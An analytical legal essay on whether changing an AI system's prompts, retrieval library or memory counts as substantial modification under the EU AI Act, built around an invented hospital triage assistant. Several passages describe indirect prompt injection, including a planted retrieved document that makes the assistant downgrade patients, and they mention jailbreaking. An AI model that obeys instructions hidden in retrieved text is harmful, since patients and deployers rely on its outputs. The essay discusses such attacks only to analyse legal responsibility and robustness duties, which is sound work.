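# When changing an AI system's context counts as modifying it in law

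## The legal test for a modified AI system and the ways context changes behaviour

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or the AI Act) regulates some AI systems in much the same way as EU law regulates lifts, toys and medical devices. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, the company responsible for it has to show that it meets a set of requirements. If the system later changes enough, somebody has to show this again. The Act's term for such a change is "substantial modification".

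Developers modify ordinary software by rewriting or adding code, but people can change what a system built on a large language model does without changing the model itself. A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed during use unless someone retrains it. Its output depends on both the weights and its context, which is everything the model receives when it produces an output, including instructions, user input, retrieved documents, earlier conversation and stored memory. Two hospitals can therefore get noticeably different behaviour from the same model by giving it different text. In-context manipulation means changing a system's behaviour through its context while the trained model stays the same, whether or not anyone intends the change. The legal question is whether this can amount to a substantial modification.

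### High-risk systems and conformity assessment

Most AI systems never face this question, because only high-risk systems must undergo assessment. Under the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 6(1) classes AI as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU product law in Annex I and the product needs a third-party assessment. Article 6(2) adds the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and border control. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs, software that scores exams and AI in robot-assisted surgery. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but an Annex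 III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The main duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that builds a system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under their own name. A deployer is an organisation or person using the system under their own authority, other than for personal non-professional activity. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, covering risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For example, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand, and must declare the levels of accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

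A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries it out alone under the Act's internal control procedure. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates for this. For medical devices and the other products in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment.

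A test result is evidence about one system, built in a certain way and meant for a certain use, so it may no longer describe the system after a change. EU product law dealt with this problem long before AI. Schnurr (2026) traces the idea of treating a changed product as a new one to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules. The paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. According to the Blue Guide, a changed product counts as new if three conditions hold: its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard has changed or the risk has grown; and someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

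Recital 128 of the AI Act applies this idea to AI. In Schnurr's paraphrase, a substantially modified system is to count as a new system and must undergo a new conformity assessment. A recital is part of a law's preamble and helps with interpretation, but it creates no duty by itself. The duty comes from Article 43(4), which requires a high-risk system that has already been assessed to undergo a new assessment "in the event of a substantial modification", whether the modified system is intended for further distribution or stays in use by its current deployer.

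The definition also affects who must meet a provider's obligations. Schnurr explains that under Article 25(1)(b), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on those obligations. A deployer who edits a system's instructions might therefore be making a minor adjustment or taking on legal responsibility for the whole system.

### What Article 3(23) requires

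Article 3(23) packs four conditions into a single sentence, and a substantial modification has to meet all of them.

The test first requires "a change to an AI system". Article 3 defines some seventy terms, but "change" is not one of them. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, on the basis of which the system produces an output. The Act therefore distinguishes a system from its input. It is much less clear which category covers a standing instruction or a library of documents, since a company might reasonably describe either one as a component of its product or as input to the model.

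The change must also come after the system's "placing on the market or putting into service". Placing on the market is the first supply of the system on the EU market. Putting into service is supply for first use, either directly to the deployer or for the provider's own use. A developer who rewrites a prompt in the month before launch is still building the system, so the definition does not apply, but the same edit a month after launch could fall within it. Article 12 also requires the system's logs to help identify "situations that may result in" a substantial modification. That wording is consistent with the idea that a modification can come to light during operation, and not only when a developer releases a new version.

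The change must also be one "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment carried out by the provider", which gives the provider some control over the outcome. Schnurr describes the breadth of that assessment as a strategic choice, because a broader assessment leaves fewer later changes outside it and so affects who in the value chain bears the burden of re-assessment. "Foreseen" and "planned" also differ in meaning. A provider can foresee that staff will paste long documents into a system without planning any change to it. The definition leaves open what the provider must have done for a change to count as foreseen, including whether a line in a risk file is enough or test results are needed.

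Finally, the change must either affect the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alter the "intended purpose for which the AI system has been assessed". The definition uses the word "affected" rather than "reduced" and sets no minimum size. Schnurr reads it as covering changes in either direction, so even a change that took a system out of the high-risk category could qualify. On a literal reading, an improvement might therefore also count if it moved the system's performance away from what the provider had documented.

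Intended purpose has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It means the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because these documents define the intended purpose, users can depart from it in practice without changing it.

Schnurr illustrates the two kinds of effect with a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it for internal promotions as well, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a function that analyses video recordings. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, Schnurr considers them likely to be a substantial modification, because they add a new purpose, new data and new functions. In a more difficult variant, the department only changes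 how much each criterion counts and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor supplies. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risk profile may have shifted. Schnurr does not resolve this case and leaves it to official guidance. Rewriting a language model's instructions closely resembles this variant.

### Systems that continue to learn

Under Article 43(4), changes to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, and to their performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires the documentation to describe these changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that keep the system compliant as it changes. The provider must also tell deployers about the changes in the instructions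 for use. Medical device law has a similar mechanism, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer have future changes authorised in advance.

The Act does not define "learn". The clearest case is what Schnurr calls online learning, in which user interactions or feedback from the system's surroundings change its performance. He adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, because changes outside those limits could bring new risks. A language model with fixed weights does not learn by adjusting those weights. But if the software around it saves notes about past cases and gives them back to the model later, the system as a whole behaves differently with experience, and one could argue that it learns.

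The distinction between systems that learn and systems that do not may matter less than it first appears, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the initial assessment foresaw or planned, for every high-risk system. Article 43(4) seems to add certainty. It tells the provider of a learning system where to record the expected changes and what legal effect recording them has, while the provider of a system that does not "learn" has to rely on the general words of the definition.

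### Five routes by which context changes behaviour

The software around a language model assembles the context again each time it calls the model. It typically joins the standing instructions, any stored notes, any fetched documents, the earlier conversation and the newest message into one text, which the model processes as a whole. The model retains none of this text afterwards, so an instruction still has an effect the next day only if the software stored it and supplied it again. How long a change made through context lasts therefore depends on storage, and it varies a good deal between the five routes.

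| Route | What it adds to the context | Who controls it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before every conversation | The provider, and the deployer where the product allows edits | Every conversation, until someone edits the prompt |
| User input | Whatever the user types, pastes or uploads | The user | The next reply, and later ones while the text remains in the conversation |
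| Retrieval | Documents that the software fetches from a library or the web | Whoever maintains the library; on the open web, anyone who can publish | Each request that brings the document up, until someone removes or replaces it |
| Conversation history | Earlier messages, including the model's own replies | The user and the system together | The session, or until the software drops or shortens the older text |
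| Persistent memory | Notes that the system stores in one session and reads in later ones | The system, under rules from the provider; often users or deployers can add or delete notes | Across sessions, until someone deletes the notes or they expire |

In practice, more than one person can control a system's context. With retrieval, one person decides what the library contains and someone else wrote the documents. The model receives a retrieved document in the same stream of text as its legitimate instructions, and it does not reliably distinguish the two. A sentence hidden in a document can therefore work as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The person who benefits from it may not have an account on the system.

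A rewritten system prompt is present in every conversation, but a new document in a retrieval library affects only the requests for which the search software selects it. Someone who replaces the library and then checks a few typical cases might see no difference, because none of those cases retrieved a changed document.

Persistent memory differs from conversation history mainly in how far it reaches. A misleading note alters the system for one person if each user has a separate memory, but if a whole department shares a memory, it alters the system for everyone, including people who don't know the note exists. Text can also move from a user's message into persistent memory without anyone deciding to reconfigure the system. For example, a user pastes a remark into the conversation and the software saves a summary of it as a note, so something that would have disappeared at the end of the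 session returns in every later one.

### An invented example: the triage assistant

Consider an invented case. A hospital's emergency department uses a triage assistant, which runs on a language model with fixed weights. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, and the assistant suggests how urgently a doctor should see that patient. A software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. After the assistant has gone into service, it undergoes five changes:

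- (A) A nurse pastes in a long case history.
- (B) The hospital rewrites the system prompt so that the assistant marks fewer patients as urgent.
- (C) A new collection of clinical guidelines replaces the library from which the assistant retrieves documents.
- (D) Corrections from staff build up in the assistant's persistent memory over several months.
- (E) Someone plants a document in the material that the assistant retrieves, and the document makes it downgrade some patients.

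None of the five changes alters the weights. All five happen after release, so they meet the timing condition in Article 3(23), and any dispute has to be about the other conditions.

Change A looks like ordinary use by a nurse, and it would be odd to require a new assessment each time. Change B has the most obvious effect. If the provider declared how many urgent patients the assistant correctly identifies, that figure may no longer be accurate in this hospital. Yet the change might take only a sentence of text, typed into a field that the provider may have included for that purpose. Change C, replacing the guidelines, could be routine maintenance, because clinical guidance goes out of date and a sensible provider would expect the library to change. Change D does not happen at a single moment, and each correction may have been right when staff entered it.

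Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting a weakness. If a planted document can make the assistant downgrade patients, as in Change E, the assistant may never have met this requirement. In that case, the fault was present at the first assessment and the attacker only exposed it. Whether the attack also modifies the system is a separate question.

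The assistant is very probably high-risk, because Annex III, point 5(d), lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". If it is also a medical device of a class that needs third-party assessment, it is high-risk under Annex I as well. For a system that falls under both annexes, Article 43(3) now directs the provider to follow the procedure in the product law, which here is the one for medical devices.

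### When the rules apply, and to medical devices in particular

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the classification rules, the requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems (previously 2 August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of Annex I (previously 2 August 2027). The postponement does not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so formally that article has applied since August 2026, but it has very little practical effect until the classification rules and the requirements apply too.

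The date for the triage assistant is uncertain. Article 113 sets one date for systems that are high-risk under Annex III and another for those that are high-risk under Annex I, but it doesn't specify which applies to a system that is both. Article 43(3) settles only the procedure. A cautious provider would prepare for December 2027.

Medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests, remain in Section A of Annex I, so the AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk medical AI, alongside medical device law. The Machinery Regulation is now in Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. For Section A products, Article 2(13) now allows some of the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 to be limited where the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify which systems and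 duties this covers.

These acts cannot limit Article 3(23) or Article 43(4), so the rule on re-assessment should still apply. But they could change how it works for a hospital. A change can count as a substantial modification because it affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and if some of those requirements no longer apply to a device, a change has fewer requirements to affect. The acts can also limit Article 25, which turns a modifier into a provider.

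### The Commission's guidelines

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to develop guidelines on, among other things, the practical implementation of the provisions on substantial modification. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* (2025) listed these guidelines as planned, along with others on the high-risk requirements and on responsibilities along the AI value chain. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (January 2026), a notice on an official EU website, still said that the Commission would develop its guidance on practical issues during 2026.

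On 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft deals only with whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on compliance obligations is to follow. In June, Schnurr still described the substantial modification guidelines as forthcoming. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported another high-risk document on 24 November, a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain deployers must carry out. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a draft or final version of the substantial modification guidelines, so they do not yet provide any guidance on prompts, retrieval or memory.

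The closest thing to an answer is Schnurr's proposal that the guidelines include a typology of changes that may alter a system's risk profile and so affect its compliance. He lists the "integration of additional data sources" and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" as changes at the level of the system, and changes to safety thresholds as changes to safeguards. In the triage example, much would depend on the exact wording. Rewriting the prompt so that fewer patients count as urgent unlocks no new capability. It would fit better as a change to a safety threshold, if the assistant's cut-off for urgency counts as one. A replaced library is arguably either a new data source or an update to the same one. The typology does not list persistent memory by name.

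Until the Commission publishes guidance, the Act can be read in three ways. The first is that anything entering the context is input, so supplying it is using the system and never changes it. The second is that how the change is made doesn't matter, and a change of context is a substantial modification if it has the effect on compliance or intended purpose that Article 3(23) describes. The third is that a change of context can be a modification only if it takes the system outside the assessed range, meaning the inputs, configurations and behaviour that the first conformity assessment covered.

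## The view that inputs are use of a system, not changes to it

A person who types a query into a search engine is using it, not modifying it. The narrowest reading of Article 3(23), here called the input view, treats supplying anything in a language model's context the same way, as use and never as "a change to an AI system". The definition's other conditions therefore never apply, so it doesn't matter whether the provider foresaw the text or what effect it had.

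### The case from the Act's definitions

Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers its outputs from its input. A system that responds differently to two different texts is therefore working as the definition describes, and a triage assistant that gave every patient the same rating would be broken. Under the definition, a system also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so its behaviour can change to some extent while it remains the same system.

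Article 3, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke compiled, also distinguishes four kinds of data. Developers use training data to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which in a language model are its weights. They use validation data to tune the remaining settings and testing data to confirm the system's performance before release. The fourth kind, input data, plainly includes the symptoms that a nurse types in. Its definition is wide enough to cover a retrieved guideline or a standing instruction too, since the system also bases its output on those.

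The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A nurse who asks the triage assistant to recommend a drug dose is misusing it in this sense. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of such misuse in advance, and nothing in the definition suggests that the nurse has altered the system.

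Recital 128 gives this view some further support. Its examples, which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) quotes, are a change of operating system and a change of software architecture. Both concern how the system is built rather than what it receives as input, although two examples in a recital cannot rule out others.

Then there is the problem of numbers. If supplying text changed a system, every query would change it. A hospital that sees 200 emergency patients a day would change its triage assistant at least 200 times a day, and each time somebody would have to ask whether the provider had foreseen the change and whether it affected compliance. Article 25 would make the results stranger still, because the original provider gives up its role when a third party's substantial modification makes that party the provider. In Change E, the attacker who planted the document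 could become the assistant's legal provider and the software company that left the weakness open could cease to be one. (An attacker who broke in and rewrote the code would cause the same absurdity, and that is certainly a change. So the example may only show that nobody should read Article 25 so literally.)

The argument from numbers doesn't rule out that some inputs could be substantial modifications. Article 3(23) already excludes ordinary queries, even if each one counts as a change, because a company that sells a triage assistant has foreseen that nurses will type symptoms into it. The input view also has the advantage of predictability. A hospital can tell in advance whether it will be supplying text or altering software, but it may need weeks of testing to find out what effect the text has.

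### Duties that already cover inputs

The input view is easier to defend because the Act has other rules for inputs. Article 13 requires the provider to include specifications for the input data in the instructions for use, where appropriate. Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow those instructions. Deployers that control the input data must also ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. All deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and suspend use.

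These duties fit two of the triage examples fairly well. In Change A, the hospital must ensure that staff follow any limits in the instructions on the length or type of document they paste in. In Change C, if the library of guidelines counts as input data, the hospital must ensure that the new guidelines are relevant to emergency triage, and it breaches Article 26 if they are meant for a different kind of clinic.

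Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Its security rules, which the planted document in Change E tests, specifically mention "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The drafters anticipated hostile inputs and made resistance to them a requirement for the original product, without suggesting that a successful attack produces a new one.

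On the input view, Change E is only a security failure in the original product. The software company stays responsible and has to repair the fault. An authority can ask the company why the assistant obeyed a sentence in a retrieved document, so the investigation would at least concern the right party. A successful attack doesn't automatically prove a breach, because Article 15 requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

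The input view is harder to apply to Change D, in which staff corrections build up in the assistant's memory. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence "input for future operations". This wording supports the input view because it treats material that returns to the system as input. But the rule is about systems that learn, and Article 43(4) deals with learning as a possible source of substantial modification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes adaptive behaviour that the provider anticipated, which it does not regard as a substantial modification, from emergent drift, which it calls the hardest case. It also argues that developers should treat an agent's runtime state, meaning what the agent holds while it operates, as "versioned architecture", which would mean giving up the input view for stored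 memory.

The gap is widest for Change B, where the hospital rewrites the system prompt so that the assistant marks fewer patients as urgent. If the provider supplied a field for local instructions and the instructions for use allow hospitals to edit it, the hospital has followed the instructions for use. The duty to supply relevant and representative data hardly applies either, because an instruction to be stricter isn't a data sample. The hospital still has to monitor the assistant, but it might discover the problem only after the assistant had rated seriously ill patients too low. Article 15 may help somewhat, since a provider that let customers change the threshold without limit may not have built a sufficiently robust system, but nobody would have to test the assistant again with the new prompt.

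*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about deployers in general. It describes their obligations under the Act as limited, even though their choices about tools, permissions and the operating environment affect how an agent performs. It suggests that Article 9, on risk management, could apply to some failures that Article 15 does not cover. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the provider may not be able to do that for risks created by a hospital's later choice of wording.

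### Why a prompt cannot reach the compute threshold

EU rules on general-purpose AI models also appear to support the input view. These models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies build them into their own products. A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of the modified model. The Act doesn't specify how large the modification has to be, so the European Commission (2025) addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

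Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

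For many language models, this formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. One of the guidelines' own examples, Model E, has 1.7 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

One third of that is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the triage assistant runs on this model and the hospital fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 100 million tokens of its own records. The same formula gives about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/120,000 of the threshold. The hospital would need to train on 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

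If the hospital rewrites the system prompt instead, there are no training tokens, so the training compute is zero. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the guidelines do not settle whether a series of small modifications should be counted together. This does not matter for prompt edits, because their combined training compute is still zero.

Processing a prompt takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. These operations don't change the weights, so they don't count toward the threshold. Even if they counted, the assistant would have to process about 36 trillion tokens to reach it, as many as the developer used to train the model.

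Two refinements in the guidelines leave the result unchanged. When a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the Commission instead uses thresholds of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Rewriting a prompt after release uses no training compute, so it falls below both. For models with systemic risk, the count can also include computation used to generate synthetic training data, but this is still computation used for training, which rewriting a prompt does not involve.

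*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells customised chatbots based on GPT-4 and a Swiss company, Unique AI, that builds AI agents for banks and insurers. Both use prompts and retrieval without changing the underlying model, and both concluded that they were not model providers. *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by another law firm, CMS, likewise explains that a company whose modifications fall short of a significant change remains only the provider of its own system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that deployers might choose prompting over fine-tuning to gain this kind of legal advantage.

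However, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is still whether the model has changed significantly. Endal and colleagues point out that the threshold may miss modifications that need little computation but considerably alter a model's risks. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. A prompt's score of zero therefore mainly reflects the Commission's choice to measure training, which doesn't capture any of a prompt's effects.

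### Hacker and Holweg's classification

Hacker and Holweg make the same criticism in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a law journal article from December 2025. They accept the one-third threshold, which they knew from an earlier consultation document, but consider it insufficient on its own. Their reasons are that it does not apply to retrieval, filters or system prompts, and that even a little fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways.

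Their alternative is a "compute and consequence scanning" test. A modification whose training compute is above the threshold counts as substantial unless there is extensive evidence to the contrary. For anything below it, the modifier scans for consequences, using methods from failure mode and effects analysis. In this engineering technique, a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to detect. If the scan finds that the modification creates major risks, the modifier becomes a provider despite the low compute.

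| Modification | Usual classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Insubstantial | Potentially catastrophic consequences, for example from nuclear or biological material |
| System prompts | Insubstantial | An instruction to produce hate speech, deception or content that violates privacy |
| Custom chatbots with their own instructions and memory | Insubstantial | A design meant to mislead, or one that impersonates doctors or lawyers without safeguards |
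| Minor fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Biased or hateful training data, or a sensitive use such as policing |
| Extensive fine-tuning, including training on human or AI feedback | Substantial | Evidence that the risks have stayed the same |
| Jailbreaking by changing internal parameters | Typically substantial | No exception given |

A later paper, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), describes the last row differently. It reports that Hacker and Holweg class retrieval, system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and jailbreaking as substantial. Jailbreaking means getting round a model's safety restrictions, often just by typing a cleverly worded message. If the summary were complete, Hacker and Holweg would be treating one kind of text as use and another as modification, which would contradict the input view.

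The original article's definition of jailbreaking includes "injecting adversarial prompts". But the article calls jailbreaking typically substantial only when someone does it by modifying internal parameters, for instance by changing the weights responsible for refusals. The later paper omits this condition. With the condition restored, the category fits the input view well enough, because a typed jailbreak doesn't change the parameters.

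The rest of Hacker and Holweg's test fits the input view less well. They conclude that any change that significantly affects a model's risk profile should count as substantial, whether or not it crosses the threshold. A message written to remove a model's safety restrictions could well meet that standard. So could a system prompt that orders a chatbot to deceive people, which they name as a possible exception. On the input view, neither is a modification, because both are inputs. Hacker and Holweg presume that context changes are insubstantial, but a serious enough risk overrides that presumption.

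*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* objects that sorting modifications this way only moves the ambiguity to the question of when a modification is substantial. That is a fair criticism of a test that depends on an undefined "major risk". The input view avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on risk, so it gives the same answer for a prompt that changes the assistant's tone and one that stops it recognising heart attacks.

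### Models and systems

The main objection to using any of this to support the input view is that it concerns models, while Article 3(23) concerns high-risk systems, which contain more than a model. A change can leave every weight the same and still alter the product the hospital uses.

Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company that builds a retrieval system to help maintenance workers, but the documents are out of date and somebody is injured. They see no reason to treat the company as the provider of a new model, because the problem arises "at the system, not the model level". They leave the problem to liability law and, where applicable, the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Their classification of retrieval as insubstantial therefore concerns the duties of model providers, and leaves open whether the hospital in Change C has substantially modified its triage assistant. The companies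 that Endal and colleagues describe are no better as precedents, since both exclude high-risk uses of their products.

In an example from Schnurr, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without using any training compute. The company licenses a general-purpose chatbot system and builds a recruiting tool by sending it CVs and a job description inside a carefully written prompt template. The underlying model stays the same, but Article 25(1)(c) applies because the company has given the system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

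A defender of the input view could reply that the rules for models and systems are related, so if prompts are normally insubstantial for models, perhaps they are for systems too. Hacker and Holweg derive their test for models by analogy from Articles 3(23) and 25(1)(b), and the Commission's guidelines cite the Blue Guide, whose approach to changed products also underlies Recital 128. But Hacker and Holweg borrow Article 3(23)'s concern with compliance and risk. Applying their conclusions to systems would bring in that concern, and with it the exceptions that the input view rejects.

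The defender would do better to concede the point about models and rely on the definitions. Articles 3(1) and 3(33) concern systems directly, and they distinguish a system from its input regardless of the compute rules. Schnurr's recruiting tool can also be reconciled with this view, since he attributes the result to the new purpose and not to a technical change. The defender could also make a narrower claim, that only what users supply during a session is input, and treat standing instructions, libraries and memory as part of the separate question of where a system ends.

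The full version of the view still leaves a gap when a system's purpose changes. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. For a system that was, the Act relies on Article 25(1)(b) and the definition of substantial modification, which requires a change to the system. Suppose a retailer rewrites the prompt of an assessed recruiting tool so that the tool also decides which employees to dismiss. If a prompt never counts as a change to the system, the retailer doesn't become a provider, although it would have become one by putting an ordinary chatbot to the same use. The retailer may have broken its duty to follow the instructions for use, but nobody would have to assess the tool for decisions about dismissal.

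## The view that a change counts by its effect, whatever its route

On the effect view, a change of context is a substantial modification whenever it has the consequences that Article 3(23) describes and the provider did not foresee or plan it. Suppose the provider of the triage assistant declares in the instructions for use that the assistant recognises 95 of every 100 urgent patients. One hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, another only rewrites the system prompt, and the figure falls to 88 at both. On the input view, the first hospital has changed the system and the second has only used it. The effect view treats the two alike, because both now miss seven more of every 100 urgent patients.

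### What the definition leaves out

Article 3(23) describes a substantial modification by its results: the change either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the assessed purpose. The definition does not mention weights, code or training. The drafters mentioned such things elsewhere, for instance in the definition of training data and the rule for systems that continue to learn, so they could have limited substantial modifications to retraining and reprogramming if they had wanted to.

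This silence does not settle the question, because the definition still requires "a change to an AI system", and a defender of the input view will answer that a prompt is not such a change. A better argument rests on what the provider tests. Article 15 applies to the whole system, and a language model without instructions is not a triage assistant. The company therefore has to test the model together with a system prompt, and its figure of 95 in 100 applies to that combination. A hospital that replaces the prompt is running a combination that nobody has tested, much as if it had replaced the model.

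The Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights also supports this reading, because EU courts interpret legislation by its purpose as well as its wording. A patient whom the assistant wrongly rates as non-urgent faces the same danger whether the error came from training or from a sentence in the prompt. How often a prompt can match the effect of training is an empirical question, but the legal argument requires only that it sometimes does.

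### Choosing a route to avoid the rules

A rule that depends on the technique also gives people a reason to choose a technique the rule doesn't cover. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that a deployer could choose prompting over fine-tuning so that it can deny having modified a system, though the effect may be the same. The paper, presented at a computer science conference in June 2025, calls this "avoision", meaning behaviour between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Such behaviour complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs, so the incentive is not trivial.

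In one of its historical examples, the paper says that when the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities to the regulated ones but were technically not "genetically modified".

There is little evidence that anyone is doing this with AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* acknowledges that avoision under the AI Act is little documented so far because the law is new, so it often relies on precedents from other fields. Prompting is also cheaper and quicker than fine-tuning, so most deployers who choose it need no legal motive. And the manoeuvre works only if the input view is correct, since a deployer gains nothing by prompting if a prompt can be a substantial modification too. The argument therefore concerns the drawbacks of a narrow reading and can't settle what the words mean. It does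 show that the effect view has a practical advantage, since an authority would never have to prove why a deployer chose one technique over another.

### The Blue Guide test, step by step

For years, EU product law has judged changes to products largely by their effects. Applying the Blue Guide's three conditions in order to the second hospital's prompt shows how this works.

1. *Has the product's original performance, purpose or type changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee?* Recognising 88 urgent patients in 100 instead of 95 is a change in performance. If the software company assessed only the prompt it supplied, it did not foresee this one.
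2. *Has the nature of the hazard changed, or has the risk increased?* The hazard is still that a seriously ill person waits too long. But the assistant now misses 12 urgent patients in 100 instead of 5, so the risk has more than doubled.
3. *Does someone make the changed product available or put it into service?* The hospital simply carries on using the assistant, so this condition may not hold. The AI Act goes further here, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current deployer.

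None of these steps depends on the technique, so a fine-tuned model with the same error rate would lead to the same answers. Schnurr adds that the Blue Guide has a parallel test for software, under which updates and repairs can count as maintenance as long as they do not affect compliance. The Blue Guide is not binding, but he points out that the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, puts a similar definition into law.

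Suppose a hospital's new prompt raises the figure from 95 to 97. Under the Blue Guide, the assistant would not be a new product, because the hazard is the same and the risk has fallen. On a literal reading of Article 3(23), however, the improvement might still have "affected" compliance. The AI Act's concept comes from the older test in the Blue Guide, so a defender of the effect view can reasonably argue that only changes for the worse, or new kinds of hazard, should count.

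### The Cyber Resilience Act guidance

In non-binding guidance published on 27 July 2026, the Commission explained how it would apply a similar test to software under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements. The CRA's definition of substantial modification has the same two alternatives as the AI Act's. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an analysis by a security company, neither the version number nor the amount of code changed decides whether a change is substantial.

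What matters is whether the intended purpose changes, or whether new or increased cybersecurity risks arise that the manufacturer had not considered. SKW Schwarz's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the criteria for judging the risks of an update. A manufacturer should examine whether the update:

- introduces additional interfaces, communication channels, execution environments or external dependencies;
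- makes new attack scenarios possible; or
- significantly changes the likelihood or potential impact of attack scenarios that the manufacturer has already considered.

In one of the guidance's examples, a system at first only displays operating data from machines, and an update then lets it control them. This is a substantial modification because the system's purpose has changed. By contrast, adding even a significant new function need not be a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned it during the original development and included it in the risk assessment. On that reasoning, a maker that adds group chat to its one-to-one messaging app does not substantially modify the app if it had already assessed and dealt with the risks of group chat.

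Small or well-intentioned changes can count too. SCHUTZWERK mentions a persistent login, a minor convenience that can matter because it may expose the tokens that keep a user signed in. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reports that under the final text, even a security update can be a substantial modification if it brings new or increased risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for instance by materially altering data flows.

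| | Blue Guide | AI Act, Article 3(23) | CRA and its guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect that counts | Different performance, purpose or type, with a changed hazard or higher risk | An effect on compliance with Articles 8 to 15, or a different assessed purpose | An effect on compliance with essential cybersecurity requirements, or a different assessed purpose |
| Role of foresight | The initial risk assessment did not foresee the change | The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment | The manufacturer had not considered the new or increased risk |
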